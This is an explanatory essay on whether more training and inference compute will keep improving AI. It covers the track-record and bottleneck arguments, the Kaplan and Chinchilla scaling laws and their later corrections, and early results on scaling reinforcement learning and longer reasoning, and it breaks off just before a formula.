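# Whether more compute will keep improving AI, and how researchers get more from the compute they have

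## What compute is and what the two sides claim

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the network does well on some task. Every adjustment takes calculation, so a developer with more compute can build a larger network, train it on more data, or both.

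AI systems have improved a great deal while developers have used more compute, and people who study AI disagree about whether this will continue. Some expect it to, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to use whatever computers they had. Others think a shortage of data, power, chips, time for experiments, or tasks whose answers a computer can check could stall progress, however much companies spend on the rest.

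### Where the compute goes

A developer uses compute in three ways. The final training run produces the model the developer releases, and it usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Researchers use experimental compute for trial runs, to find out whether an idea works before they rely on it in a large run. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, including to generate the text it produces while reasoning towards an answer.

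The final training run gets most of the publicity, but research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The uses of compute also overlap, since training with reinforcement learning includes a good deal of inference because the model has to generate a great many attempts.

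Bengio and colleagues list three inputs to AI progress: compute, data, and better algorithms for training and running models. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer has four times the chips and a method three times as efficient, the new run should do as well as one with twelve times the chips under the old method. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a definition from researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. They define effective compute as the increase in scale that would match a given performance without any innovation. For a single improvement, researchers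 call the same quantity its compute-equivalent gain.

This conversion assumes that the old method would have achieved the same result with enough additional compute. Bengio and colleagues note that some algorithmic advances enable new kinds of capability, which the old method might not reach with any amount of compute. A factor that researchers measure on small runs also may not hold for large ones.

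### Three meanings of "hitting a wall"

People who talk about AI hitting a wall may have any of three events in mind.

Sometimes they mean that each unit of compute buys less than the one before. Take an invented model whose test score rises by five points whenever its developer multiplies the compute by ten. Going from 1 unit to 10 buys five points, and so does going from 100 to 1,000, so the price of a point has risen a hundredfold. Nothing has broken. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, the scores lie on a straight line, and progress looks steady for as long as the developer can keep multiplying. Returns on a curve like this diminish from its very first point, so it makes little sense to ask when they began to. (The fitted formulas that predict a model's error or score from compute, data and size are called scaling laws.)

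Sometimes they mean that compute will stop growing, because investors lose patience or because nobody can supply the chips or the electricity. Capability could still rise after that, because a method twice as efficient doubles effective compute even when the number of chips is fixed.

And sometimes they mean that capability itself stops growing. This could happen while compute is still going up, for instance if developers ran out of useful training data. A full score on a test is easy to mistake for this. Once models answer every question correctly, the score can't rise any further, so it is a poor guide to whether the models are still improving.

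When costs rise, progress can still be steady if budgets grow fast, but it will be slow if budgets are frozen, unless better methods make up the difference. So two people can disagree about whether AI has hit a wall and both be right, if one means cost and the other means capability.

### The track-record argument

Those who expect progress to continue argue roughly like this:

1. The compute available to AI researchers has grown enormously over several decades.
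2. As it grew, researchers found methods that turned it into better systems.
3. Compute will go on growing.
4. The future resembles the past in whatever respect allowed researchers to succeed.
5. So researchers will again find methods that exploit the new compute, and AI will keep improving.

Advocates usually spend their effort on the historical claims and leave the two about the future unstated.

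The best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan projects as if computing power will stay the same, in which case the way to improve results is to add human knowledge of the subject. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

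Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat methods with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for human-specified features such as edges. In his view, built-in knowledge helps at first each time, but its gains level off and it gets in the way, and an approach based on search or learning finally overtakes it.

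Sutton's examples support his comparison of two ways of doing research better than they support a forecast. He chose prominent cases that had already ended in success, so problems on which more compute did not help were unlikely to be included. His "eventually" has no deadline, and success in Go came two decades after success in chess. He also assumes that the price of calculation will keep falling. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week (Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*). Sutton's account of vision does leave room for a reply, because the networks he praises still contain convolution, a human-designed method that applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

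A year later, the essayist who writes as Gwern (2020) made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion parameters that the company OpenAI had announced that May. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

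The reasoning is that a network learning to predict text picks up letter frequencies first, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. It then has to learn harder things, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or freezes, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can now speak. Mistakes of this kind add little to the average error. Gwern estimates that guessing "he" or "she" at random would add less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the unit of information) to a model's error, compared with always choosing correctly, while people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. He therefore thinks the last and smallest reductions in error require something like understanding.

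Gwern contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under that hypothesis, researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute mainly helps them search.

Gwern's version of the track record goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had stalled for 30 of its first 50 years for lack of hardware. Moravec expected sufficiently powerful supercomputers to exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. Gwern uses the term "hardware overhang" for compute that exists but that nobody has yet used for AI. "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come," he writes. He also quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who recalled that the team behind a game-playing system "kept waiting to hit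 a wall", meaning a point where its performance would stop rising.

Gwern also had doubts. Training by prediction might need more text than exists, or absurdly larger models. The network design might be unable to learn abstraction, or the model might keep absorbing surface facts forever. He also knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. This last point limits the argument most, because a forecaster can then say that abilities will come, but not which ones or when.

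Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up. An earlier sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, had set out Gwern's reasoning step by step but disagreed about what the results meant. Its author expected larger models to produce text that sounds more like the product of abstract reasoning, without being "smart" in any way that GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, was not. Someone can therefore accept that prediction error will keep falling and still deny that this brings a new kind of ability.

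### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was investigating AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to make the question concrete in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). (An "OOM" is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) He asks what would have happened if computers had magically become a trillion times faster in 2016. Projects that actually took about 10^23 FLOP could then have used 10^35. He sketches five designs for such projects.

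OmegaStar scales up AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, to the size of a human brain and trains it on tens of thousands of games and the text of the internet. Amp(GPT-7) starts from a language model with 10^17 parameters and arranges copies of it into a bureaucracy that splits tasks into sub-tasks. An evolutionary process keeps the arrangements that work best. Crystal Nights evolves creatures in a simulated world. Kokotajlo cites an estimate of 10^41 FLOP for repeating natural evolution, so this design would have to use a million times less compute. Skunkworks applies automated trial and error to engineering simulations. Neuromorph scans a human brain, fills in the missing detail at random and runs the result. Kokotajlo estimates that one simulated year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP would cover 10^10 runs, or 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

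Kokotajlo gave this world a 90 per cent chance of having transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The estimate mattered because the researcher Ajeya Cotra had built a forecasting model around how much compute such a system would need with current knowledge. Her median was roughly 10^35 FLOP, meaning she saw a 50 per cent chance that this much would be enough. Kokotajlo estimated that a reader who raises that chance to 80 per cent should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

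One reader objected that the designs describe inputs and leave the outcomes to the imagination. Amp(GPT-7) evolves its bureaucracies for 50,000 generations, while the same scheme on GPT-3's budget would allow about 1,600. The reader asked why 50,000 would be enough and why nobody had tried the smaller version. Kokotajlo conceded that he had left much of the case for the outcomes unwritten. Another reader considered applying Neuromorph to a nematode worm with 302 neurons, for which a comparable search would cost about three dollars, and asked why nobody had made a convincing artificial worm. Kokotajlo was unsure whether anyone had tried his method, and thought small brains were harder to simulate per neuron. If that sort of search has been tried on the worm and failed, though, the obstacle was not a lack of compute.

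The most instructive exchange was about smaller increases in compute, such as a millionfold one, since nobody expects a trillionfold jump soon. Kokotajlo argued that a person who becomes confident that 12 orders of magnitude are enough should take the probability they had given to higher requirements and spread it over all the lower ones, in proportion to the probability each already had. A critic replied with an example using two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Suppose you learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. Spreading the lost 25 per cent in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67 per cent, but the coins are independent, so the right answer is still 50. Similarly, learning that a design works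 only at 10^35 FLOP may tell us little about whether 10^29 would be enough. The critic is right that spreading the probability in proportion needs its own justification. Kokotajlo still has a fair point that it would be odd to be very sure of needing 11 orders of magnitude and nearly sure of not needing 13.

### The bottleneck argument

Kokotajlo had to amend his hypothetical so that memory and bandwidth (the rate at which chips exchange data) grew along with calculation. Reviewers objected that bandwidth has in fact grown far more slowly. An aerospace engineer made a related complaint about Skunkworks: in that field the limit is often good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes about in zero gravity. Both objections belong to a more general argument:

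1. Better AI needs several inputs together, among them compute, data, methods, experiments and some way to check the model's answers.
2. A surplus of one input makes up only partly for a lack of another.
3. So the scarcest input sets the pace.
4. At least one input may soon grow much more slowly than compute, or stop growing.
5. That researchers got round earlier shortages does not show that they can get round the next.
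6. So progress may slow or stall even if compute keeps growing.

An input is a bottleneck when its shortage limits progress in this way. A workaround is a change of method that gets more capability from the same chips, or the same capability from fewer. The most important claim is that inputs can partly substitute for one another, which economists express in formal models of scarce inputs. If a training run needed compute and data in fixed proportions, doubling the compute alone would achieve nothing, whereas if efficient methods could fully replace either, a shortage of one would not matter for long.

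The two sides can draw different conclusions from the same facts about training data. Bengio and colleagues point out that high-quality text is finite. A developer who runs short can use images and video, or have a model write its own practice problems and learn from the answers that turn out to be correct. The second approach works well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but poorly for strategic planning, where nobody can check them quickly. An optimist will say the developer has overcome the shortage of text, while a pessimist will object that progress now depends on a supply of checkable tasks.

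There are historical precedents for both sides. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and pair each with a historical case. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed once researchers had found the drugs that were easiest to discover. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for five decades, and DNA sequencing sped up as new techniques replaced old ones.

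The bottleneck argument also has a weakness, because some input is always the scarcest and so anyone can make the argument at any time. Gwern complains that eminent researchers spent the mid-2010s explaining why brute force could not work, and that few of them reconsidered when it did. To forecast anything, a proponent has to say which input will run short, roughly when, and why the known workarounds will not be enough.

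### What would count as evidence

Much of the dispute arises because the optimistic position can mean two things. One is that compute alone is enough, so present methods will keep producing better systems as they are given more of it. Gwern's strong hypothesis is close to this. The other is that extra compute will let researchers discover whatever other methods they need, which is nearer to Sutton's view and to the weak hypothesis. Kokotajlo's position is between the two. He starts from the ideas of 2020, but several of his designs use the compute to search for new ones.

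Only the narrower claim is easy to refute. A researcher can test it by holding the method fixed, adding compute and seeing whether the model improves. If it doesn't, a defender of the broader claim can always say that the right method hasn't been found yet. That reply is useful only if the defender sets a time limit or gives a reason to expect new methods at a certain rate.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
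|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Whether compute alone improves a model, and how fast the cost of improvement rises | Whether the pattern holds beyond the largest run in the experiment |
| Retrospective studies | Whether better methods kept arriving, and how much compute they saved | Whether as many remain to be found |
| Case reports | Whether a developer got round a particular shortage | How often such attempts fail, since developers have little reason to publish failures |
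| Observation of released models | Whether capability rose along with compute | Which input was responsible, since several change at once |
| Supply projections | Whether compute can keep growing, and which input might run short first | Whether investors will pay, and what the compute will buy |
| Economic models | How far better methods can stand in for scarce compute | Whether the model's assumptions fit AI research |
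| Expert surveys | What informed people expect | Whether they are right |

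## Controlled experiments: how model quality changes with pre-training compute

Pre-training is the easiest stage of AI development to study by experiment, because researchers can change the amount of compute and keep almost everything else the same. They pick one network design and one body of text, then train dozens or hundreds of models that differ only in their number of parameters and amount of training text. They measure how well each model predicts text, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to estimate the results of runs that no one has done yet.

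A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error at that position is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this error over a large amount of text to get the loss, which is measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

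Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text.

### The first fitted curves

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiment on transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. On logarithmic axes, the error of the best model at each level of compute fell along a nearly straight line across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The fitted formula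 makes the error proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent.

Other features of the network mattered much less. The error of a 6-layer model was within 3 per cent of that of a 48-layer model with a similar number of parameters. This fits the scaling hypothesis that Gwern published later that year, at least for prediction error.

The team also found that the gains dwindled if they enlarged the model without adding text, or added text without enlarging the model, which bears on the bottleneck argument. A developer had to increase both, and the fitted curves suggested using ten times the compute to train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. Developers put most of their extra compute into size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens.

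### Chinchilla

Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gave a different answer to the same question. The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, error fell and then rose as model size increased. Models that were too small couldn't make use of all their text, and models that were too large used up the budget before they had trained on enough. The sizes with the lowest error showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should double both.

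They also fitted a formula to the final errors:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

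Suppose a developer has 10^24 FLOP. A larger model shrinks the size term but leaves less compute for training on text, which raises the text term. With these constants, the predicted error is lowest at about 41 billion parameters and 4.0 trillion tokens. The size term is then 0.10 and the text term 0.12, so the predicted error is 1.69 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 1.91 nats. The table below repeats the calculation for larger budgets, and its last column uses corrected constants from a later replication.

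| Compute (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Error, published constants | Error, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

With the published constants, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.066 nats and the second by 0.046. Each increase removes about 30 per cent of the remaining error above E, so the reductions keep getting smaller. Together, the two increases use a hundred times the compute to lower the error from 1.91 to 1.80, which raises the probability the model gives the right token on a typical guess from 14.8 to 16.5 per cent.

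Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) carried out the replication in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered data from 245 training runs using the coordinates and colours of the points in a published graph. The published formula fitted these runs badly. One reason was that DeepMind's paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the DeepMind authors later confirmed. DeepMind's confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

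The correction also changes the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this ratio is around 70 under DeepMind's fitted formula and about 20 under their own, which agrees with DeepMind's other analyses. At 10^24 FLOP, the optimum under the corrected constants is 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. The corrected E is 1.82 instead of 1.69, which leaves 0.06 nats of removable error at 10^26 FLOP, against 0.11 with the published constants. The fits therefore agree fairly well on how much the next tenfold increase in compute will reduce error, but much less well on how far error can eventually fall.

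### A better result from the same compute

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding on a full-sized model. Training Gopher had taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and they estimated that the best model size for that much compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

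Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every benchmark. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 academic subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly, against Gopher's 60.0. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1 per cent against 54.4. It also takes less compute to run, because it has a quarter as many parameters.

The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored some numbers at higher precision, and both changes had helped in small tests. In a cleaner comparison at 10^21 FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, roughly the size that the new analysis recommended, finished with lower error than a 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed the 2020 advice. Later studies have tried to estimate how much of the field's subsequent progress came from this correction.

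Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the earlier recipe favoured models that were too large partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled adjustments to the parameters. A training program usually makes large adjustments early on and small ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model and took some of their readings partway through. A model stopped halfway hasn't had its small final adjustments, so its error is higher than if the researcher had planned a shorter run from the start. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text.

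The other problem was that the models in the 2020 study were small. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to the embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The 2020 study didn't count this table's parameters. In a giant model the table is a tiny share of the total. But one of the smallest models in the study had two layers and used 128 numbers per token, so with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens its table holds 6.4 million parameters, compared with about 400,000 in the rest of the network. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to small models and left out the table, they got almost exactly the 2020 advice. So the two teams' results were mostly compatible, and the mistake was extending a pattern from tiny models to huge ones.

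Developers now often deliberately depart from the 20-token rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, which costs somewhat more in training but makes every answer cheaper.

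The formula can also estimate the effect of a shortage of text, which matters because the stock of usable text is finite. Suppose the developer with 10^24 FLOP and 4.0 trillion tokens can find no more text. If the developer raises compute a hundredfold and uses all of it to make the model larger, the predicted error falls from 1.91 to 1.83. A balanced increase in model size and text would have lowered it to 1.80, so the larger model alone achieves about 70 per cent of the full gain. Further compute would help very little, because the text term in the formula stays the same and keeps the predicted error above 1.81 however large the model gets. These predictions are for models far outside the range that DeepMind tested. The formula also describes models that read their text roughly once, so it doesn't predict how much a second or third reading would help.

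### What a steady improvement costs

The philosopher Toby Ord has used these results to argue that AI scales very badly. Under the 2020 formula, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute (20 doublings). If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the error, as Ord does, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists usually consider a problem impractical to solve when the compute it requires grows that fast. The graphs in the 2020 study look encouraging partly because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the line.

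The compute used to train released models follows the same pattern. By Ord's figures, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so each clear improvement took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before. If steady improvement requires a similar multiple each time, compute has to grow exponentially. Better algorithms don't change this if they only cut the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, say three, because the next improvement still needs a large multiple. The Chinchilla formula implies even slower progress. Its E term stays constant, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers error by less than the last, by 0.066, then 0.046, then 0.032 at 10^27 FLOP.

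Ord's arithmetic is right, but its importance depends on how much a fall in error improves a model. As a rough guide, the formula puts Chinchilla's error about 0.06 nats below Gopher's with the published constants and about 0.03 below with the corrected ones, or 1 to 3 per cent of the total. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and nearly 11 points higher on BIG-bench. If small falls in error regularly bring gains like these, 1 divided by the error is a poor measure of how useful a model is. Ord acknowledges that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that developers were impressed by the early curves because they could still afford to spend thousands of times more.

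CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, related compute budgets to the share of AI-written computer programs that pass their tests. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65 to about 75 per cent, or about $9 million for each extra point. CSET extrapolated that a billion dollars would bring the rate to only about 80 per cent and a trillion dollars to 90, so each extra point between those budgets would cost about $100 billion. Part of the rise in cost per point comes from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and the increase from a billion to a trillion dollars would still halve the number of failures.

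CSET noted that record pass rates had already beaten the extrapolated figures, because users had found more inventive ways of applying existing models. The curve implies that a 90 per cent pass rate would take a trillion dollars, but that assumes no such improvements. It is still useful as an estimate of how much extra compute alone improves performance. CSET also raised the possibility that a small gain in performance might "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability, in which case the cost per percentage point would be a poor guide to whether the money was well spent.

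### Whether the curves hold for larger runs

A fitted curve is most valuable to developers for predicting the results of a much larger run. In 2026 an open research group tested such a prediction with a suite of models called Delphi. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes one model in the suite. The group fitted a scaling law to small runs and registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The run's final error was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, which had used 300 times less compute than the run.

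That success depended on more than the standard formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting seven of the suite's larger runs, at 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, from the smaller ones. The Marin group's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, and an ordinary Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. In the worked example above, which uses different text, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by only 0.11, so a forecast that misses by 0.149 could be wrong by more than the improvement the developer hopes to get.

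Part of the trouble is that many researchers train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that model size and the amount of training text then always rise together, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two on the error. Many sets of constants fit the data equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. The team trained about 1,900 models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, and found that scaling laws fitted to varied combinations of size and text predicted new runs better in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. They checked the designs of 24 published studies and found that 13 didn't vary the ratio enough to meet the team's target.

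The accuracy of predictions also depends on the form of the formula. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a formula with no term for irreducible error, similar to the one from 2020, was too optimistic by 0.50 nats about the 12-billion-parameter model in the public Pythia family. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and the amount of training text depend on each other. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. But when the fit used the full set of runs, the two formulas did almost equally well at the farthest distance from the fitted runs, so it isn't settled which is better. Researchers can't easily find out by comparing old papers. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, found that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting could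 change the conclusions, and that many studies left out details needed to repeat the work.

Some recent results are more reassuring. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports DeepMind's practical advice on model size and the amount of training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that models with only a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, though it advises care in extrapolating from such small models. These disputes are mostly about how fast the error falls.

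All of this evidence comes from runs that used far less compute than the largest ones. The Delphi forecast ended at 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Gopher used and about 200 times less than Ord's figure for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments with 0.1 per cent of the compute, but a company has little reason to publish a forecast that failed. Outside researchers have good evidence that a careful fit can hold as compute grows a few hundredfold, but very little evidence of whether it holds at the scale developers now use.

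### From prediction error to ability

The experiments control what goes into a model and measure its error in predicting text, in nats. Any claim about what the model can do also needs evidence linking that error to performance on the tasks people use models for.

Some evidence supports this step. Kaplan and colleagues found that error on other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with error on the web pages. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained some small models on repeated text and others on paraphrases. Models with the same prediction error did about equally well on other tasks, regardless of how they were trained. But the largest of these models had 600 million parameters, and few of the abilities that people now argue about appear at that size.

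Results for larger models are less consistent. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of one large test collection, but scored lower on four of the 57 MMLU subjects. It got 32 per cent in college mathematics against Gopher's 37, and 38.6 in econometrics against 43.0. Differences of this size on a single subject could be due to chance, but they show why a lower average prediction error doesn't guarantee progress on a particular skill.

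Below about 10^21 FLOP, models in the Delphi suite scored close to random guessing on standard tests, even as the probability they gave to the right answers rose smoothly. The tests count only whether a model picks the right answer, so this improvement doesn't raise the score until the right answer becomes more probable than the other options. This supports the reply to Ord, because a small, steady fall in error can produce a fast rise in test scores, but it also makes forecasting harder.

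The Marin Community therefore predicted test scores in two steps. It used its scaling law to forecast the probabilities, then converted them into scores with an S-shaped curve. A controlled experiment supports only the first step, because the curve was fitted to models from other developers, which differ from one another in many ways. Both steps describe models straight after pre-training. Reinforcement learning can then change how well a model does on a task without any change in pre-training compute.

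## Controlled experiments: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A developer who has finished pre-training can spend more compute on the model in two ways. Reinforcement learning trains it further, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Longer reasoning leaves the parameters unchanged and lets the model write more before it answers, or try the same problem several times. If either gives good returns, a developer who runs short of training text still has a use for more chips. There are fewer experiments on these methods than on pre-training, and they are newer.

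### How reinforcement learning works

The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a collection of problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to one problem. A program scores each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against tests. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable, and moves on to the next problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran this process on 80 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation), using 64 to write solutions and 16 to adjust the model.

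The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. OpenAI had already shown with its o1 models that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, but it hadn't said how it trained them. DeepSeek's method compares each solution with the model's other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are correct, with correct answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct solution a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These weights set the direction and strength of the adjustment to the model.

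If all 16 solutions are right, or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Developers pre-train the model first because an untrained network would almost never write a correct solution to reinforce.

According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a companion model to R1, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute DeepSeek used for pre-training. Enlarging a stage this small adds little to the total at first. The table shows how total compute grows if a developer starts from R1-Zero's proportions and repeatedly multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by ten.

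| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of R1-Zero's | Total training compute, as a multiple of pre-training | Rise in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 1,000 | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

### Reasoning longer and trying again

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer, and every token takes compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times more than benchmarks usually allow. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier parts. It could submit up to 999 answers, and a second model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

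Charlie Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that using extra compute well when a model is answering can improve results more than adding parameters can. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but longer reasoning adds a cost every time the model does it.

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10 per cent, the chance is 65 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 44. When p is 0.1 per cent, it is 1 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a thousand. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. On a mixed set of problems, the first few attempts solve nearly all the problems the model can solve fairly reliably, and later attempts add fewer and fewer new solutions.

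Epoch AI found this pattern on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, over 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once seemed to be levelling off below 50 per cent. The share rose to 57 per cent when Epoch counted every problem that any available model had solved on any run, and Epoch guessed that unlimited runs of all those models would still solve less than 70 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch had corrected the problem set since its earlier study, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the ceiling on repeated attempts seems to have been a limit of the models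 available at the time.

### Where the reinforcement-learning curve flattens

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and used them to measure the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that were correct. Their formula is:

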